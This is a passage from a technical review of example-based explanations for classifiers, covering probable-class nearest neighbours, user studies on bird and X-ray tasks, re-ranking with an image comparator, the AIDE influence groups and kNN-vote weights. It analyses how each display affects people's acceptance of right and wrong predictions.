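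The practical effect of this depends on which candidates the method ranks, and Ford and Keane describe them in two ways. In one passage, the method ranks all training images in the predicted class. In another, a nearest-neighbour module first retrieves candidates from that class, and the method then ranks them by the new score instead of by proximity.

If the method ranks examples for the class as a whole, every query with the same predicted label gets the same three examples. A neat 4, a careless 4 and a 5 that the network mistakes for a 4 would all get the same explanation. The examples show what the class looks like, but not why the network put this particular query in it.

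If the method ranks a shortlist of the nearest class members, the query does affect the result, and the size of the shortlist determines how much. The method returns the three nearest neighbours if the shortlist has three candidates, and the fixed set if it includes the whole class. Ford and Keane don't give a size, but a developer could check whether the query affects the examples in a particular implementation by running two very different queries with the same predicted label and comparing the results.

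Using a fixed set of examples for each class could also explain part of the benefit in the user study. The 36 queries came from six classes, so if the predictions were spread evenly, each set of three images would have appeared about six times. Participants could have learned these images and used them as a chart of the script, which might explain why they answered faster. Comparison with a group given a permanent chart of typical digits would show whether the method helps more than a chart does.

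Such a chart can still help someone decide whether to accept a label, because it gives a standard of comparison that does not shift towards the query. It also partly reflects the network, since LIME and SAGE identify regions that influence its predictions. But an engineer who wants to know why the network mistook a particular 5 for a 4 would learn little from images that accompany every predicted 4. The nearest members are more informative for that purpose, though they are also the most likely to make the mistake look right.

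## Showing examples from several classes

When the examples are typical members of the predicted class, the reader still sees only one class. Probable-class nearest neighbours show one example from each of several classes, so the reader can judge which fits the query best.

### One example from each probable class

1. Run the query through the model and list the K classes with the highest probabilities.
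2. For each of these classes, find the training example with that label whose embedding is nearest to the query's.
3. Show the K examples.

Showing examples from several classes means applying the label filter K times, once for each of K classes. In the earlier six-example case, where the model predicts A for a query whose true label is B, the ordinary filter shows a1, a2 and a3. With K = 2, this method shows a1 and b1, and b1 is closer to the query than a1.

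A larger K makes it more likely that the true class appears. *PCNN* reports how often the true bird species was among a classifier's most probable ones, so we can calculate how many of the classifier's errors each display would include the true species for.

| Species shown | True species among them | Share of errors where the reader would see the true species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.86% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.10% | 51% |
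| 3 | 95.53% | 68% |
| 5 | 97.48% | 82% |
| 10 | 98.64% | 90% |

Just one alternative would cover half the errors. Each further species adds less and gives the reader another bird to compare.

Unlike an unfiltered search, this display always contains K different labels, so their variety doesn't indicate an error. The reader has to compare how closely each example resembles the query. When the model gives one class nearly all the probability, the other examples may suggest more doubt than there is. In the user study, for example, one participant saw five species for a prediction of "Indigo Bunting" with 100% confidence.

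### The bird study

For the user study, the researchers recruited 60 volunteers from their own institution who had no special knowledge of birds and gave them the distinction task. Of these, 33 saw the five nearest photographs of the predicted species, while the other 27 saw the nearest photograph from each of the five most probable species. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn at random from a pool of 300 right and 300 wrong ones. Both groups saw the model's confidence in its prediction, but not the probabilities of the other species.

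| | Predicted species alone | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Reported overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw five species rejected more than twice as many of the wrong predictions, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. Based on the spread between participants, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 19 to 36 percentage points for the gain on wrong predictions and 5 to 17 for the loss on correct ones, so both effects are probably real, though their sizes are uncertain.

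The overall gain of ten points is slightly too high because the first group saw a larger share of wrong predictions, on which both groups did worse. The pool was split evenly between right and wrong predictions, but the random draws gave the first group 525 wrong predictions out of 990 and the second 404 out of 810. With equal numbers of each, the scores would be 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about eight points.

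In an equal mix of right and wrong predictions, the predictions people accepted would be right 61% of the time with examples from five species, compared with 54% with examples from one. About 71% of the predictions they rejected would be wrong with either display. That share would have been smaller with five species if people had just rejected extra predictions at random, so they did not simply become more suspicious.

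The experiment also cut the number of examples people saw of the predicted species from five to one. A single photograph can't show how much a species varies with sex, age or pose, which may be why people rejected some correct predictions. Showing three photographs of the predicted species and one each of two others might prevent some of these rejections, but no group saw that combination.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a study with dog breeds. According to their slides, people again identified more of the errors, and overall accuracy rose from 63.55% to 69.21%.

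### The effect of the error rate

The classifier in the bird study was right on 88.59% of the full test set, not on half of it. At that accuracy, the study's rates would give an overall accuracy of

$$0.8859 \times 0.7978 + 0.1141 \times 0.4931 \approx 0.763$$

for five species and

$$0.8859 \times 0.9099 + 0.1141 \times 0.2228 \approx 0.832$$

for the predicted species alone. The display that did better in the study would therefore do worse by about seven points. Five species cost 11.21 points on right predictions and gain 27.03 on wrong ones, so the two displays break even at a model accuracy of

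$$\frac{27.03}{27.03 + 11.21} \approx 0.71 .$$

The participants' variation makes this figure imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from 58% to 84%, which is still below the classifier's accuracy.

| Model accuracy | Accept every prediction | Predicted species alone | Five species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| 71% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 88.59% | 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% |

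Accepting every prediction would give 88.59% accuracy, higher than people achieved with either display. But in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish performing well by always following a highly accurate system from appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. By that standard, showing five species worked better. People who saw five species rejected wrong predictions 29 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 13 points when they saw only the predicted species.

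These calculations assume that people would accept and reject predictions at the same rates if errors were rarer. They might not, because someone who learns that the model is usually right will probably reject fewer predictions. They would then reject fewer correct predictions but accept more errors. A study at the normal error rate would show whether this happens, but it would need many more judgments to include enough errors.

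### When one mistake costs more than the other

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong prediction and rejecting a right one. The study's rates give the following numbers of each error for 1,000 predictions at the classifier's actual accuracy.

| | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every prediction | 114 | 0 |
| Predicted species alone | 89 | 80 |
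| Five species | 58 | 179 |

Showing examples from five species instead of one results in about 31 fewer accepted errors but 99 more rejected correct predictions. The switch is worthwhile if accepting an error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction. For a hobbyist naming birds in the garden, the two mistakes matter about equally, and accepting every prediction is best. For a doctor, sending a healthy patient for another test may do far less harm than missing a cancer. If we count a rejected correct prediction as 1 unit of harm and an accepted error as 20, the total harm is about 2,280 for accepting everything, 1,850 with examples from one species and 1,340 with examples from five.

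The predicted-species display is hardly ever the best choice in this calculation. If accepting an error is less than about 3.1 times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction, accepting everything is best. Above 3.2 times, showing five species is best. Rejections were about equally reliable with both displays, so if rejecting a prediction is worthwhile at all, the display that helps people catch more errors is better.

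At the normal error rate, only about 24% of the predictions that people rejected would be wrong, whichever display they saw, so a rejection is a reason to check the prediction again rather than discard it. *PCNN* also warns that a display with several classes could harm urgent, high-stakes decisions if it reduces people's confidence too much.

### Re-ranking predictions with the same examples

A program can also use these examples to improve the prediction before anyone sees it. The researchers trained an image comparator, a second network that receives two photographs and estimates the probability that they show the same class. If $C_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ and $S$ is the comparator's output, the new score is

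$$C_c(x) \times S\bigl(x, \mathrm{NN}_c(x)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_c(x)$ is the nearest training example labelled $c$. The program calculates this score for the ten most probable classes and predicts the one with the highest score.

For the Elegant Tern that the classifier mistook for a Caspian Tern, the slides give these values.

| Species | Classifier's probability | Comparator's output | Product |
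|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Elegant Tern | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

The Elegant Tern moves into first place. Across the bird test set, re-ranking raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%.

The comparator learns mostly from difficult pairs. The researchers paired each training photograph with close matches from its own species and with the nearest photograph from each of nine other species to which the classifier assigned a high probability. When they took the mismatched pairs from random species instead, accuracy after re-ranking was only 86.55%.

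The comparator's training matters because the classifier's own embedding does not separate such close cases well. Ranking the ten species by cosine similarity to the single nearest photograph of each lowered accuracy to 60.20%. Using the comparator's output alone gave 87.72% accuracy on birds, but on dogs it lowered one classifier's accuracy from 78.75% to 75.34%. Multiplying that output by the classifier's probability improved accuracy more consistently.

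Re-ranking 1,000 queries took 64.55 seconds, about seven times as long as the 8.81 seconds for the classifier alone. Skipping every class with a probability below 1% cut the time to 28.95 seconds and reduced accuracy by 0.08 points. This rule left about 2.5 species per photograph on average. A developer could also apply it to the human display, so that people see alternatives only when the classifier gives them at least a 1% probability. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce unnecessary rejections.

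The bird study used the re-ranked predictions, so the remaining errors were ones the comparator had missed. These may have been unusually hard for people to spot too, and a five-species display might expose a larger share of an ordinary classifier's errors. The examples also contributed to the prediction, because the program compared the query with them before choosing a label. They explain the re-ranking, but not how the original classifier arrived at its probabilities.

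### Examples without a prediction

A developer can also show examples from every class and leave the decision to the reader. Liu and colleagues call this neutral decision support. It shows the nearest example of each class,

$$\{\mathrm{NN}(x, h, D_c) : c \in \mathcal{Y}\},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes and $D_c$ contains the training examples labelled $c$. The model's prediction stays hidden so that it cannot bias the reader, who names the class instead of accepting or rejecting a label.

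Their persuasive policy also hides the prediction but uses it to choose the examples, pairing the nearest example of the predicted class with the furthest example of the other.

Liu and colleagues tested both policies on laypeople with two tasks, distinguishing butterflies from moths and recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays. They again compared a standard embedding with one trained partly on human judgments of similarity, which came from 80 people for the insects and 100 for the X-rays. Another group saw a random example of each class.

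| Task | Policy | Standard embedding | Embedding trained on human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and moths | neutral | 60.5% | 95.3% |
| Butterflies and moths | persuasive | 79.5% | 97.8% |
| Chest X-rays | neutral | 63.8% | 79.1% |
| Chest X-rays | persuasive | 77.0% | 90.0% |

With random examples, people were 77.5% accurate on the insects and 65.9% on the X-rays. On the insects, neutral examples from the standard embedding were significantly worse than random ones. A neutral choice of classes is not enough if people can't see how the examples resemble the query. Liu and colleagues also point out that, close to the boundary between two classes, the query and both examples may look too similar for people to distinguish. Examples further from the boundary might then be more useful.

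Hiding the prediction prevents people from copying it, but it also withholds useful information. The standard X-ray model was 97.3% accurate, while people using the best neutral display were 79.1% accurate. Laypeople would have been more accurate if they had seen the prediction and always followed it. Neutral support makes more sense for experts, or where a person must make an independent decision.

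These results also provide little evidence about how people respond to model errors. The butterfly model misclassified one of 40 test photographs (97.5% accuracy). On the X-rays, errors made up 2.7% of the test set, so even if they had misled every participant, average accuracy would have fallen by no more than 2.7 percentage points.

The persuasive policy could still be dangerous in the few cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a patient has pneumonia but the model predicts "normal". The policy shows the normal X-ray most like the patient's and the pneumonia X-ray least like it, so a person who chooses the closer match will say "normal". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may work against the user here. If people sided with the predicted class equally often whether it was right or wrong, their 90.0% accuracy would imply that they followed the model on more than 90% of its errors.

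The persuasive display looks more balanced than a display with a label filter because it contains an example from each class, but it represents the other class with its least suitable member. The label filter at least lets readers imagine the other class for themselves. Including an example from the other class helps people notice errors only if the method chooses it because it resembles the query.

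### Choosing examples by what the user already suspects

In influence-based methods, a training example from another class can also support the prediction. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) sorts influential training examples by whether they support the prediction and whether they carry the predicted label. Which groups the user sees depends on whether the prediction seems right, wrong or doubtful.

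| Group | Effect on the prediction | Training label | Shown when the prediction seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | supports it | predicted | right, wrong or doubtful |
| Support by contrast | supports it | another | right or wrong |
| Oppose | works against it | another | wrong or doubtful |
| Oppose by contrast | works against it | predicted | wrong |

For a spam message about a secret admirer, the support group includes a similar message and an advertisement for a dating service. The "support by contrast" group includes an ordinary text about a date on Sunday. That text is labeled as not spam, but it supports the spam prediction because it helps the model distinguish the two kinds of message.

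The method keeps only examples whose influence is extreme compared with the rest. From those in each group, it chooses a set $E$ of $k$ examples that maximises

$$\sum_{x' \in E} \bigl(\alpha\, \lvert I(x', x) \rvert + \beta\, P(x', x)\bigr) + \gamma\, D(E).$$

$I$ is the example's influence on the prediction, $P$ its similarity to the query and $D$ the diversity of the set. The similarity term keeps out unusual examples that influence almost every prediction but have little to do with this one. An outlier can still appear if it resembles the query. The diversity term avoids near-copies, which filled the top four places when Nematov and colleagues used ordinary influence functions on the secret-admirer message.

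In a two-class model, switching the label in the query's loss turns every supporting example into an opposing one. Nematov and colleagues define influence with the query's actual class, so when the prediction is wrong, a developer has to use the predicted label instead. Otherwise, the "support" group will contain examples that work against the prediction.

The method has a more serious problem when the user doesn't know the true label. If a wrong prediction looks right, the user sees only the two groups of examples that support it. Some of these examples come from the other class, but the method selects them because they favour the prediction. The user sees evidence against the prediction only if they already doubt it. The display for doubtful predictions is a better default in this case because it shows supporting examples beside opposing ones from the other class.

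Showing examples from several classes helped explain a model's prediction for a photograph of a dog and a fish. The model predicted "dog", but the recorded label was "fish". The opposing examples suggested that annotators tended to label photographs with both animals as fish, and that the model had not learned this rule well. Requiring examples to share the predicted label would have removed those opposing examples.

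Nematov and colleagues also investigated why the model had labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". All the supporting and opposing examples contained people, which suggested that the model associated people with dogs. They then found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them. This makes the explanation plausible, but a proper test would also count the fish photographs with people in them that the model classified correctly.

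*AIDE* offers better evidence, using planted labelling rules like those in the study of class outliers. Some messages were rule-breakers, which matched a rule but had the opposite label. Across three rules, they made up 80% to 90% of the examples in the method's opposing group, compared with 10% to 25% of the strongest opposing examples from RelatIF. When a query follows the rule, the rule-breakers have a different label from the prediction, so a label filter would hide them.

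The method's user study asked 33 volunteers for their opinions. Of the 16 who knew more about machine learning, 88% agreed that the explanation helped them understand a wrong prediction, compared with 67% of the other 17. All the volunteers agreed that contrast between the groups of examples was useful. The researchers did not include a rival method because they worried that volunteers would guess which answers the researchers preferred. The volunteers also did not have to detect errors, so the study shows that they liked seeing several groups of examples, but not that seeing them would lead people to accept fewer wrong predictions.

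### Weights that add up to the prediction

Another way to decide which classes belong in an explanation is to show every training example that contributed to the prediction. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, do this by replacing the network's output layer with a vote among the k nearest neighbours in its embedding. Each neighbour has a weight of $1/k$ and all other training examples have a weight of zero. The score for class $c$ is

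$$\hat{p}_c(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\,[y_i = c],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of training example $i$ and $[y_i = c]$ is 1 if its training label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Suppose seven of ten neighbours are cats and three are dogs. The score is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the prediction is "cat". If a label filter removed the dogs, the displayed weights would add up to 0.7, and a reader could tell that something was missing. If the developer rescaled the weights to add up to 1, the explanation would make a divided vote look unanimous.

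The examples and their weights fully account for the vote, which answers Dodge's objection that neighbours are sound explanations only for a classifier that uses neighbours to decide. They don't fully account for the original network, whose output layer might give a different answer. Dong and colleagues found that, with a suitable layer, the vote was about as accurate as the network or better on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, but the two could still make different errors.

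The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of neighbours. On the digit and clothing images, middle layers gave the highest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 of a 20-layer network came close to the network's own accuracy, but layer 15 did much worse and retrieved images from several other classes. A wider mix of labels among the retrieved examples can therefore come from a poor embedding rather than a difficult query.

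Unlike probable-class neighbours, this method can fail to show the reader an alternative. For a photograph of a cat, all ten neighbours from layer 14 appear to have been cats, so the explanation looked the same as it would with a label filter. A photograph of an unusual dog could get the same ten neighbours if its embedding fell among those of the cats. A per-class search would show the reader the nearest dog, if "dog" was among the classes it searched.
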